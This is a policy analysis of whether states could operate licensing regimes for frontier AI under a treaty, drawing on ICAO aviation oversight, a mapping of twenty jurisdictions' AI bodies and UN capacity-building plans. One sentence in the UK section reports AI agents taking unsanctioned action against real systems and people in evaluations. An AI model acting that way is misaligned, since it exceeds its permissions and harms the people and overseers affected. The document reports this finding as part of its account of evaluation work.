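# Regulatory capacity gaps in states asked to license frontier AI development

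## What a licensing treaty would ask of a state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose abilities could endanger public safety. A licence is permission that a developer, model or data centre must have before an activity begins, and that a regulator can refuse or withdraw. Governments already license banks, medicines and airlines this way. A treaty could extend this approach to frontier AI by requiring every party to forbid unlicensed frontier development on its territory and to apply the same minimum conditions, called harmonized licensing criteria, before granting a licence.

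A state can sign a licensing treaty without being able to carry it out. To judge applications, a regulator needs legal powers, skilled staff, money and access to information, which together make up its regulatory capacity. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is a proposal for global AI rules by academics and two Microsoft employees. They expected the United States and China to build capable agencies but thought the same machinery "infeasible for smaller or less developed states to create or maintain". The regulatory capacity gap is the difference between what the treaty would require of those states and what their institutions can do.

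The duty would fall on the host state, meaning the state where a developer trains a frontier model or has its seat. That state would have to write the criteria into its own law and apply them effectively to firms. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body check both, much as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the rules against money laundering, examines whether authorities carry out the laws on their books. A state without a regulator could adopt the criteria by copying a statute, but applying them would be harder.

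### Why the criteria would have to be common

A model trained in one country can reach users everywhere over the internet, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it with far less computing power than its training took. Trager and colleagues therefore argue that regulating country by country would leave some jurisdictions with inadequate rules and others with incompatible ones, while competition pushed firms and governments to accept more risk. A common minimum standard removes the advantage a state gains from hosting AI development under the loosest rules.

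States can agree on minimum standards without putting them into practice, as happened in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards and audits how states apply them, had been issuing common standards for decades when its Assembly acknowledged in 1992 that they need effective government oversight to work. ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017) describes missing or insufficient oversight as a common problem and one reason states could not fully comply, and concludes that a lack of oversight in one state threatens international flying as a whole. ICAO's *The Critical Elements* makes the same point about aviation security, using the image of the weakest link.

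The comparison with aviation is imperfect. A government that distrusts another state's aviation authority can keep that state's airlines out of its airspace, but it can't reliably keep out a model, which is a file that can cross a border undetected. A weak AI regulator could therefore do more damage abroad than a weak aviation regulator. But almost every state has airlines to oversee, while frontier development is concentrated in very few places, and a state that never receives a license application does no harm by being unable to assess one. Trager and colleagues reproduce figures that put private AI investment in 2022 at about $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China and $0.6 billion in Finland, which ranked fifteenth.

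The counterargument is that strict rules in the countries that usually host frontier AI development would make unprepared states more attractive to developers, and that know-how and computing power are already spreading. The effect on developers is a prediction, because no licensing treaty is in force and nobody has observed how they respond to one.

A weak regulator could also cause harm by failing to protect its records. A licensing authority collects details of developers' training methods, hardware and security, and a thief who cannot get into a developer's network may try the authority's instead. Trager and colleagues consider this a serious danger of any regime, national or international.

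### Where the major powers stand

No treaty in force obliges any state to license frontier AI, and as of late November 2026 the government of the United States, the leading AI power, opposes the idea. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme instead. Developers may ask the government whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides. They may then give officials access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

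Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reads that clause as an explicit prohibition of licensing, but its wording is narrower. It stops agencies from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, and does not bind Congress or repeal anything in other statutes. The clause still leaves little doubt about the administration's intent. Lennett recounts that some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, and that the White House abruptly pulled a nearly identical draft in May after prominent technology figures campaigned against it. By late November President Trump had declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

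Bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits and evaluations before deployment, but none has yet become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field. Some US states have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. On Tam's account, the California and Illinois laws require disclosure and audits but do not make developers wait for permission. The heads of three leading laboratories want more oversight than Congress has enacted, though they disagree on its form. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an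 industry-funded body that starts with voluntary reviews, and Sam Altman of OpenAI favours an international forum that uses access to models and markets as leverage.

Washington and Beijing have kept to narrower matters. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A separate channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational in mid-November (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). The supply chain accord between the United States and nine partners binds them to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and disruption, which is a different task from judging models.

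The closest thing to political support for a treaty came on 22 September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the signatories, and the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. The signatories also asked that countries in every region have access to the expertise and trusted evaluation needed to judge the technology, so they were already aware of the capacity gap.

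In November, France and Japan backed a non-binding, French-led declaration on sharing information and early warnings. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes an Ottawa law professor who doubts that the declaration can work without regulators to follow it up. All 193 UN member states held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer, one of a run of such meetings covered in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

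### Three licences and their thresholds

No treaty text exists, so the most useful guide to what one might contain is the three-licence scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues. The scheme does not depend on a treaty, because it would tie compliance to trade, but a treaty could adopt the same criteria.

The proposal has three licences. The first covers the development and deployment of a frontier model. Its example threshold is training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The second covers the firm that trains such models, and depends on the firm's security, its policy on sharing models and its record of compliance. Its threshold is also an amount of computing, but the proposal gives no figure. The third covers data centres and their operators, with an example threshold of more than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips. Operators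 would have to account for every such chip they buy, protect the models on their machines against attack, and report customers who train frontier models. They could not sell computing power to an unlicensed firm or for an unlicensed project.

The data-centre licence matters most for states with small AI industries. A country that never hosts a frontier developer may still have a commercial data centre with a thousand advanced chips, and would then need a working licensing authority.

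Two laws now in force also set thresholds for computing power, both of them higher. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers that cross either threshold must chiefly assess and reduce the model's risks and report to the authorities, but they do not need a licence or other prior approval. A treaty would therefore need to settle on one threshold, although the existing ones differ tenfold, and attach a stronger requirement to it.

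Regulators would also have to keep up with technical changes and possible workarounds. Better algorithms reach the same abilities with less computing, so Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust any such threshold over time. They also note that systems built on top of an existing large model can transform its abilities, which a count of the computing used in the original training run would miss. For data centres, they suggest that total computing speed may be a better measure than the number of chips, and they warn that a developer could split one training run across several sites, each too small to need a licence.

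### One application, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a developer based in a mid-sized state wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a local data centre with 20,000 advanced chips. The planned compute is thirty times the 2023 example threshold and three times the EU's, but below Korea's. The state has joined the treaty and must now decide whether to license the training run.

A state would need a statute that makes unlicensed training above the threshold unlawful, names the body with authority to refuse a licence, and covers data centres as well as developers. Without one, an official who tried to stop a training run would probably lose in court.

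The developer files its plan with the licensing authority before training starts. In the scheme of Trager and colleagues, the plan lists the hardware to be used and includes a "model card" summarizing the training procedure and data. The authority needs the power to demand missing information, staff who can notice what is missing, and a secure place to store the answers.

**Technical assessment.** Before training there is no model to test, and the abilities of frontier models are hard to predict. The licensing authority therefore has to assess the plan before training and the finished model before release. The developer or a third party may run the tests, but the authority still has to judge whether those tests could have revealed a danger. Some tests only require typing questions and reading answers, while others require access to the model's internal parameters or its training environment.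 Trager and colleagues observe that the expertise to write standards sits largely in a small number of private organizations, the firms that would be applying for licenses.

**Inspection** requires the authority to check the file against the facts, partly by arithmetic. Suppose each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the 20,000 chips perform 10¹⁹ a second, so the declared run should take 3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 35 days. If the records show the chips at full load for 70 days, an equal amount of computing went into something the developer did not declare. Getting trustworthy records from the data centre is harder than the arithmetic, and for that the authority needs the right to enter and inspectors who understand the equipment.

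The licensing authority grants the licence, refuses it, or grants it on conditions, such as safeguards against copying the model's parameters or retraining it for forbidden uses. It must give reasons that would survive an appeal and are consistent with how other parties to the treaty apply the same criteria. A regulator that cannot understand the evidence is left to either approve every application or refuse them all and drive developers elsewhere.

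The authority needs the power to fine a developer that breaks a licence condition and to withdraw its licence. In Trager and colleagues' design, an international body may do the technical monitoring for a state that asks for it, but the home state still imposes the legal penalties. Licensing data centres gives even a small state a practical means of enforcement, since it can order the operator to stop supplying the developer with computing power.

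### The eight critical elements as a checklist

Handling a single application also depends on a standing institution. For aviation, ICAO lists eight critical elements of a state's safety oversight system, and its auditors score states against them. Training slides from ICAO (2011) assign the first five elements to establishing the system and the last three to implementing it.

| ICAO's element | What an AI licensing authority would need |
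|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | A statute that bans unlicensed frontier development and gives the authority power to demand information, enter premises, refuse, fine and withdraw |
| 2. Specific regulations | The harmonized licensing criteria in binding form: thresholds, required tests, security rules, and a quick way to amend them |
| 3. State system and functions | A named body with its own budget, at arm's length from the ministry that courts AI investment |
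| 4. Qualified technical personnel | People who can evaluate models, test security and read data-centre records |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Test suites, secure computers to run them on, and incident reports from other states |
| 6. Licensing and approval obligations | A written procedure that ensures no run starts and no model goes out before approval |
| 7. Surveillance obligations | Repeated checks that licence holders still meet the conditions, including after they modify a model |
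| 8. Resolution of safety issues | The means to make a holder fix a fault, and to suspend the licence until it does |

The translation in the right-hand column fits some rows better than others. The rows on legislation and organization carry over with little change. Elements two and five carry over less well because an aviation authority can take its technical standards from ICAO, whereas an AI authority has no settled standards to take. Trager and colleagues called model evaluation an emerging field in 2023, and the governments that signed the September 2026 call were still asking for common standards to be coordinated.

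A new authority could most easily neglect element seven, surveillance, because the work seems finished once a licence is granted. ICAO defines surveillance as proactive checking that holders "continue to meet the established requirements". It reserves its most serious finding, the "significant safety concern", for a state that lets a holder keep using a licence without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to flying. The AI equivalent would be a model that stays on the market under a valid licence after its safeguards have failed, in a state where nobody has the skill to notice.

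## Which AI regulators exist and what they lack

Many governments outside the United States and China already have public bodies that work on AI, and a licensing treaty would build on them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts these bodies and the rules they work under. The working paper, published in August with a request for comments, found that governments have set up bodies able to test AI models but have mostly given them no power to act on the results. The researchers come from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, and The Future Society, a policy organization that co-leads a campaign for international bans on some AI capabilities.

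### What the mapping counted

Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen states and territories plus the European Union, all places where no locally headquartered developer had trained a frontier model. They set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, as California's law does. The sample includes France, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea as well as Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. They chose it partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so they warn against generalizing from it.

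Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept only documents that defined general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) or dealt with risks specific to it, such as help with making biological weapons. From these they took every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model proposed most of the coding, a researcher checked each entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each place. The researchers collected 382 provisions from 101 documents and recorded 205 absences where a complete search found nothing.

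The researchers also listed the public bodies that the documents named.

| What Schwab and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI | 144 |
| Bodies that existed before they took on AI | 113 |
| Bodies that governments created for AI | 31 |
| "Dedicated AI regulators" | 9 |
| Bodies created for AI that hold formal enforcement powers | 4 |
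| Provisions on evaluating or verifying AI | 136 |
| Evaluation provisions in binding law | 6 |
| Binding provisions that make a model's developer evaluate it | 2 |

These counts probably overstate how much regulation exists. Five of the nine "dedicated AI regulators", in the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, are institutes that study or test AI and have no enforcement powers. The four AI bodies with enforcement powers are two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the EU's AI Office, and a Kenyan office that has only been proposed in a bill. The researchers counted a body as having enforcement powers if it held any, even if it had never used them on AI, and did not record whether it had the staff, money or skill to use them. But they also left out defence and national security, where some governments may do their most serious testing of models.

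The two provisions that bind developers come from the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. According to the working paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, but a later section cites Article 30 of the Korean law as one. The later passage deserves more weight because it is more specific. The paper also lists Taiwan among places with no provision on evaluation, although its summary table shows one. Neither error changes the main result, because there are very few binding duties either way.

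### Why test results rarely have consequences

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body whose job includes evaluating AI, and of these only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The other ten can publish results or advise a minister, but they could not order a developer to change a model or keep it off the market, even if their tests showed that the model could help an amateur make a nerve agent.

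Schwab and colleagues trace this to the order in which governments have acted. Twenty-three of the 136 evaluation provisions create institutes, test environments or toolkits without requiring anyone to be tested. Singapore has published some of the most detailed testing methods in the sample, including checks for specific technical attacks, but does not require developers to use them. Where rules do call for an evaluation, the organization that built or uses the system usually conducts it. Ninety provisions allow self-assessment, and only thirty allow an independent assessor.

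Twenty-one provisions mention safety testing, but the great majority do not specify which benchmark to use or what result would count as a failure. Only two call for human uplift testing, which measures how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A licensing authority that inherited these rules would struggle to refuse an application on technical grounds, because the developer could reply that its model had not failed any test.

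Older institutions hold most of the legal power over companies. About 48 percent of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, including only four of those created for AI and roughly 65 of the 113 older ones. The older bodies include financial supervisors, data protection authorities and ministries. Their guidance can influence companies even when it is not legally binding. For example, the UAE's central bank issued a guidance note on AI in 2026 that has no statutory force, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

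A government could therefore ask an existing regulator to license frontier AI. The regulator would have experience with inspections, penalties and appeals, but its current powers would be too narrow. A financial supervisor, for example, can give orders to banks but not to the company that built the model the banks use. Schwab and colleagues found that four of the 97 provisions covering a single sector call for an evaluation of the model itself, and none of the four is enforceable.

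Some of these gaps are deliberate. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that states without a frontier developer cannot realistically constrain those based elsewhere and should govern how people use AI instead. On that view, a state has little reason to give its testing institute powers over developers it does not host. The argument is weaker for a state that has joined a licensing treaty, because it would have promised to judge any developer that applied.

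Treaty membership has not created such powers so far. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024 and is the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention covers AI systems in general, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that it imposes no duties on its parties specific to general-purpose models.

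### Missing staff, missing authority and missing access

A public body can fail to regulate a frontier developer because it has nobody who understands the evidence, it has no legal power over the developer, or the developer does not let it see the model and its records. Kenya, the UAE and the United Kingdom illustrate these problems in that order, although each has more than one.

**Kenya** may soon have an AI regulator with legal powers but without the staff to use them. Its Artificial Intelligence Bill, introduced in the Senate in February 2026, would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with enforcement powers, impose mandatory duties on companies that provide AI, and have a regulator accredit private AI auditors. The bill was still in committee at the end of July. If it passes, the commissioner will have to find people who can judge a developer's tests, or at least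 tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one. Kenya belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government institutes run joint tests. Membership could give new staff methods to work from, but Kenya would still have to find the staff.

The **UAE**'s new AI body lacks legal authority over private developers. On 14 June 2026 the government approved a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority that reports directly to the cabinet. According to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026), it merges the functions of three bodies that dealt with the digital economy, digital government and data. Schwab and colleagues list it among the four AI bodies with enforcement powers. But the government's announcement, in Zawya's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing the Artificial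 Intelligence and Data Authority*, gives it the narrower task of ensuring compliance "across federal entities". Mondaq's legal commentary *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* cautions against assuming that it already has regulatory or enforcement powers over private companies.

The two readings can both be right, since a body may have formal powers over ministries and none over companies. Licensing requires power over companies, and the UAE has no general AI law that would provide it. The new authority would also have a conflict of interest as a licensing body, because its functions include increasing the digital economy's share of national output, and refusing to license a large training run would work against that goal. The government plans to train 80,000 public employees to use AI agents, but that is a different skill from judging whether a model is dangerous.

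The **United Kingdom** has the skills to test frontier models, but its access to them depends on the developers. Its AI Security Institute tests what the models can do, how much they help people who want to cause harm, and how well their safeguards hold. The institute's first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

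However, the institute has no statutory mandate, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit. The country's twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI are in two laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on a model's developer. Schwab and colleagues report similar problems among private testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which also work with developers' consent. These testers describe their access as inconsistent and say developers give them days for tests that need weeks.

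A licensing law would give regulators legal authority and improve their access to developers. A developer that needs permission has a reason to open its files, whereas today it gains little by showing them to the British institute. Access would remain difficult where a foreign company rents a data centre but keeps its records and engineers in its home country, because the host state would deal mainly with the data centre's operator. A law cannot create skilled staff, so Kenya would be further from a working licensing system than the United Kingdom even if both passed the same law.

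### What is known about poorer states

The mapping includes no country from the World Bank's low-income group, and the evidence on such states is thin. The less wealthy states it does include have more plans than institutions. Schwab and colleagues found one relevant document in Nigeria, a bill that would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. They found a criminal statute but no rules on evaluation in Peru, and nothing in South Africa, because the government had withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

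Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills with mandatory duties for AI providers. These bills are among the most demanding in the sample, so ambition is not the main shortage, but none has become law. Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. A treaty deadline might speed up such bills.

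The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Researchers at Chinese universities and institutes wrote the report, and a University of Cambridge academic co-led the project. They graded each country on 22 indicators and counted how often it had "relatively stable arrangements". Across all countries, 51 percent of the grades for institutions and organization reached that level, compared with 34 percent for technical safety and evaluation.

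The individual indicators show a similar gap between rules and the means to apply them. Of the 24 countries, 16 had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only 7 had them for resources and the capacity to implement rules, and 5 for controlling how developers deploy risky models.

High-income countries did best. The report rates upper-middle-income countries and the poorer group similarly overall, but rates the poorer group as weaker in technical safety and evaluation. That comparison is fragile because the poorer group has only three countries. They may also be unusually active, since the researchers would have little to assess in a country with few public documents on AI.

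For the states that neither study covers, the available evidence is older, second-hand and mostly about government use of AI. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites the Oxford Insights index of government AI readiness, in which Sub-Saharan Africa scores well below every other region, and a 2024 United Nations survey, which found that very few countries had rules for the responsible use of AI in public administration. A state that has not yet regulated its own use of AI is unlikely to have a body that can examine a frontier developer.

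Readiness scores are a rough guide at best. Albayaydh and Flechais report that seven leading AI readiness indexes agree only weakly, with average correlations between 33 and 47 percent. They study cybersecurity, where international organizations have used one model to assess more than 85 countries. The model rates institutions such as laws, agencies and awareness campaigns, so a country can score well without showing that any of these reach the public. Case studies from Uganda describe national progress that ran ahead of implementation. A treaty body that judged AI regulators by their statutes and organization charts could likewise overestimate what they do in practice.

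### Where the first applications would arrive

Outside the United States and China, it is easier to identify where developers are headquartered than where they could train a model. Using outside estimates, Schwab and colleagues found no developer in the nineteen states and territories they studied that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They name two borderline cases, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, which train and release general-purpose models below that threshold.

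Whether France and Canada had to act at once would therefore depend on the treaty's threshold. At 10²⁴ operations, the example Trager and colleagues gave, both countries should expect applications from their own companies. At 10²⁶, they could have no applicants at first, although growing training runs might change that quickly.

The location of computing power is harder to establish. Schwab and colleagues scored each place out of ten for resources and computing infrastructure. The score averages up to six measures, including the presence of six large cloud companies, the number of notable AI models, the size of the chip industry and reserves of critical minerals. The table compares the eleven highest-scoring places with what the mapping found about their regulators.

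| Place | Resources and computing score | Public institute that studies or tests AI | Binding duty on developers to evaluate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6.49 | None named | None |
| Japan | 6.48 | Yes | None |
| South Korea | 6.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | 5.48 | Yes | Through EU law |
| France | 5.42 | Yes | Through EU law |
| India | 5.17 | Yes | None |
| United Kingdom | 4.78 | Yes | None |
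| Canada | 4.50 | Yes | None |
| Singapore | 4.25 | Yes | None |
| Israel | 4.09 | None named | None |
| UAE | 3.91 | None named | None |

The score is a poor measure of where a frontier training run could take place. Taiwan probably owes its first place to its chip industry, the largest in the sample by market value, but chip factories do not train models. The UAE could host very large data centres even with few minerals and no chip industry. A treaty body would need a count of advanced chips by country, which the data-centre licence in Trager and colleagues' scheme would produce.

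The poorest states would probably not receive the first license applications, since South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Peru all score below two. Early applications are more likely to go to states whose testing institutes have no enforcement powers, so the first thing regulators lacked under a treaty would often be legal authority. South Korea is the best prepared of the states that have written their own rules, although its law covers only models that meet a computing threshold, a state-of-the-art test and a severity test.

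Canada is less prepared, although it has a developer, Cohere, close to the frontier. Its 2026 strategy promises to expand the national AI institute, and its research council recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that economy-wide AI regulation was unlikely because the government prioritizes commercialization, and that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. If Cohere applied for a licence under a new treaty, Canadian officials could probably find people to test the model, but they would first need a law allowing them to refuse the licence.

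## The case for helping each state build its own regulator

A foreign expert can tell a government that a model is dangerous, but only the government can order the developer to stop. Searches, court orders and fines rest on national law, except where states have given such powers to a common institution, as the EU's members have. International inspectors need the host state to give them access to a developer's records or data centres and to act on their findings. Every host state therefore needs its own authority, however much technical help it gets, and the case for building national regulators is that this authority should understand the decisions it makes.

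Trager and colleagues, too, recommend helping states develop regulatory capacity, despite their doubts about smaller states. They think a state that let an international body monitor its firms would not fully comply unless it credibly linked that monitoring to its own enforcement, so that firms correct failures promptly.

Trager and colleagues also favour national oversight because it protects secrets. They expect that an international body examining the most advanced firms would probably spread knowledge of how those firms train their models, since anyone who examines a frontier model closely enough to judge it may learn this. A regulator in the developer's own country keeps that knowledge within the country. The argument only works for states that can keep their files secure, and Trager and colleagues accept that a state with weak cybersecurity may prefer to let an outside body monitor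 its firms.

Officials who understand the technology can also bargain better with developers. A developer looking for a site wants land, electricity and a quick decision. A government that knows what a training run involves can ask for something useful in return, such as early access to the finished model or prompt reports of incidents. This is a prediction rather than a finding. Knowledge is also only part of a state's bargaining power, because a developer with other possible sites can still walk away.

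The same knowledge would help a state influence the licensing criteria. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, argues that a basic level of national skill equips regulators to write effective rules and lets a country participate meaningfully in international standards work. For example, Kenyan evaluators could show that testing a model's safeguards in English misses failures in Swahili. Without evaluators, Kenya's delegates could object that they weren't consulted, but they would lack this kind of evidence.

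Many governments want a say in how AI is governed. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" shaped by others, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

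### How ICAO turns an audit finding into a project

ICAO has a working system for helping weak regulators. Its auditors examine a government's oversight, not its airlines, and ICAO's *Another “No Country Left Behind” success* describes the audits as a way to help states decide where to invest first. When the auditors report a significant safety concern, their most serious finding, ICAO's regional office and the state can agree on a "tailored plan of actions", which the government endorses. ICAO and the state then carry out the plan through a technical assistance project, in which visiting experts train inspectors and help revise their manuals. This work is part of No Country Left Behind, ICAO's campaign to bring every state up to its standards.

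The help comes from several donors at once. Some states lend inspectors, training schools offer free places, and ICAO adds money from its regular budget and from its Safety Fund (SAFE), to which states contribute voluntarily. ICAO then sends a validation mission to check whether the state receiving help has corrected the fault.

Kazakhstan's experience shows how the training works. In 2009, ICAO's auditors found a significant safety concern about its oversight of aircraft operations. According to ICAO, its regional office and Technical Cooperation Bureau led the response with experts from Portugal, Turkey, Singapore and Ukraine, and Kazakhstan paid part of the cost. Uniting Aviation's *ICAO EUR/NAT Technical Assistance Programme* describes how two instructors took Kazakh inspectors along on inspections of thirteen airlines and other operators. Validation missions followed in 2014 and 2016,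 and the second confirmed that Kazakhstan had resolved its concerns.

An AI authority could train staff in the same way. A new evaluator would examine a real application alongside an experienced one, and would learn which documents to request and which answers to doubt. But Kazakhstan's inspectors had thirteen operators to practise on, while a state that expects one licence application in several years would have none. Its trainees would need to work abroad, in a country with developers to oversee.

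### The Kyrgyz Republic after its 2016 audit

ICAO's auditors found two significant safety concerns in the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016. One passage of ICAO's account places both in the certification and continuing oversight of airlines, while the closing summary places one in aircraft operations and the other in personnel licensing, the system for deciding who may fly or maintain aircraft. In both versions, the country's aviation authority was not checking its industry properly.

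The project ran from February 2017 to May 2019 and included eleven missions. On one mission in January 2018, ICAO's experts spent three days with Kyrgyz inspectors, planning a national safety programme and sharing their experience of licensing personnel and certifying airlines, according to ICAO (2018).

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine, United States | Experts who trained inspectors on site and reviewed their handbooks |
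| Training schools in France, the United Kingdom and Singapore | Free places on their courses |
| ICAO's regional office | Leadership of the project and 71 working days of staff time |
| European Union | A separate assistance project with its aviation safety agency |
| International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body | Help for airlines with their own safety audits |
| Interstate Aviation Committee, with money from Airbus | Safety workshops |
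| Kyrgyz government | Changes to aviation law, more money for the authority and new inspectors |

The last row matters most for the objection that training confers no legal power. That objection is correct, since even a fully trained inspector cannot enter a building unless a statute allows it. ICAO dealt with this by approaching the politicians who could change the law. In May 2017 the president of its Council met the prime minister and the speaker of parliament in Bishkek, and ICAO records that the talks covered strengthening the aviation authority and carrying out the related legal agreements. ICAO's secretary general discussed the reforms with the prime minister in January 2018. During the project the state made substantial changes to its aviation legislation.

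The Kyrgyz government also had a commercial reason to act, because the European Union had banned the country's airlines since 2006. An AI treaty that offered training but no penalty for inaction would lack that pressure. To create it, Trager and colleagues propose that member states refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of advanced chips to those countries. The chip restrictions would most affect states that want to host large data centres, which are the states that matter most here. A treaty could also tie each stage of assistance to a legal step, for example by sending trainers only after a government had introduced a licensing bill.

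ICAO reports that the Kyrgyz Republic resolved both concerns. The country's effective implementation score, ICAO's audit rating of how fully a state has put its oversight system into practice, rose from 65.28 to 72.41 percent, although one passage in ICAO's account applies the increase only to personnel licensing and aircraft operations. The gain is real but modest, and ICAO was describing its own project and chose which project to publicize. The case is good evidence that assistance can work, but we can't infer much from it about how often it does.

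Help continued after the project ended. By late 2022 British advisers were reviewing Kyrgyzstan's national safety programme with World Bank funding, according to Halldale's *CAAi to Review Kyrgyz Republic’s State Safety Programme* (2022). An ICAO audit in August 2024 gave the country a preliminary score of 85.76, according to Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan receives high rating in ICAO audit*. The article gives the 2017 score as 81.43, which does not match ICAO's figures, so the size of the later gain is uncertain. The European ban was still in force when the results came out, eight years after the audit that started the project.

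### Keeping the people who have been trained

Fifteen Kyrgyz inspectors received classroom and on-the-job training, but ICAO does not report how many stayed at the authority. If a few had left for airlines, it would have lost much of what the donors taught. The risk is greater in AI because the firms applying for licences are also likely employers of anyone who can evaluate a model, and they can pay far more than a ministry.

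In his report, Guterres suggests incentives for graduates to stay in their country and ways for experts abroad to contribute. He also expects that a stronger base of universities, start-ups and research institutions would create skilled jobs and limit emigration. These measures might help a country keep its engineers but would do less to help a regulator keep them, since the new start-ups would compete for the same people.

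A better answer is to build an authority that can survive resignations. The Kyrgyz authority gained revised handbooks, a changed law and a larger budget from the project, and it kept them when an inspector left. An AI authority could likewise keep its test suites, written procedures and records of past decisions, so a new evaluator would not start from nothing. It would still have to train replacements regularly. Guterres's report notes that AI skills need constant updating and continuing investment, but the fund it proposes would be "time-limited", with an exit strategy. A regulator whose training budget ended after four years could lose its skills soon afterwards.

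### What the UN offers on AI

Most of the UN's many plans for AI capacity-building concern using AI rather than licensing it. Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions from governments, philanthropies and possibly companies. Over two to four years, it would help the least prepared countries acquire a minimum of computing power, data, skills and models, along with a national AI strategy. According to his report, 59 percent of UN member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no such strategy in 2024.

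At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres gave the fund's target as $3 billion, which he called less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). He also promised to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, a report in Kenya's Eastleigh Voice. These are statements of intent, whereas SAFE has already paid for inspectors' training.

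ICAO's projects for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic began with a specific fault in a regulator, which the donors were meant to fix. The proposed AI fund would instead start from a country's general lack of development, and regulators would compete for money with hospitals, farms and start-ups that want to use AI. A government could meet all the fund's goals and still have nobody who can interpret a developer's test results.

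Existing courses have a similar limit. A programme listed by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, trains people from African countries and small island states in ethical AI policy. This is useful for drafting laws but does not teach them to test a frontier model. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the chairs' summary of the Geneva dialogue records calls to move beyond access to AI and build the capacity to govern it. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

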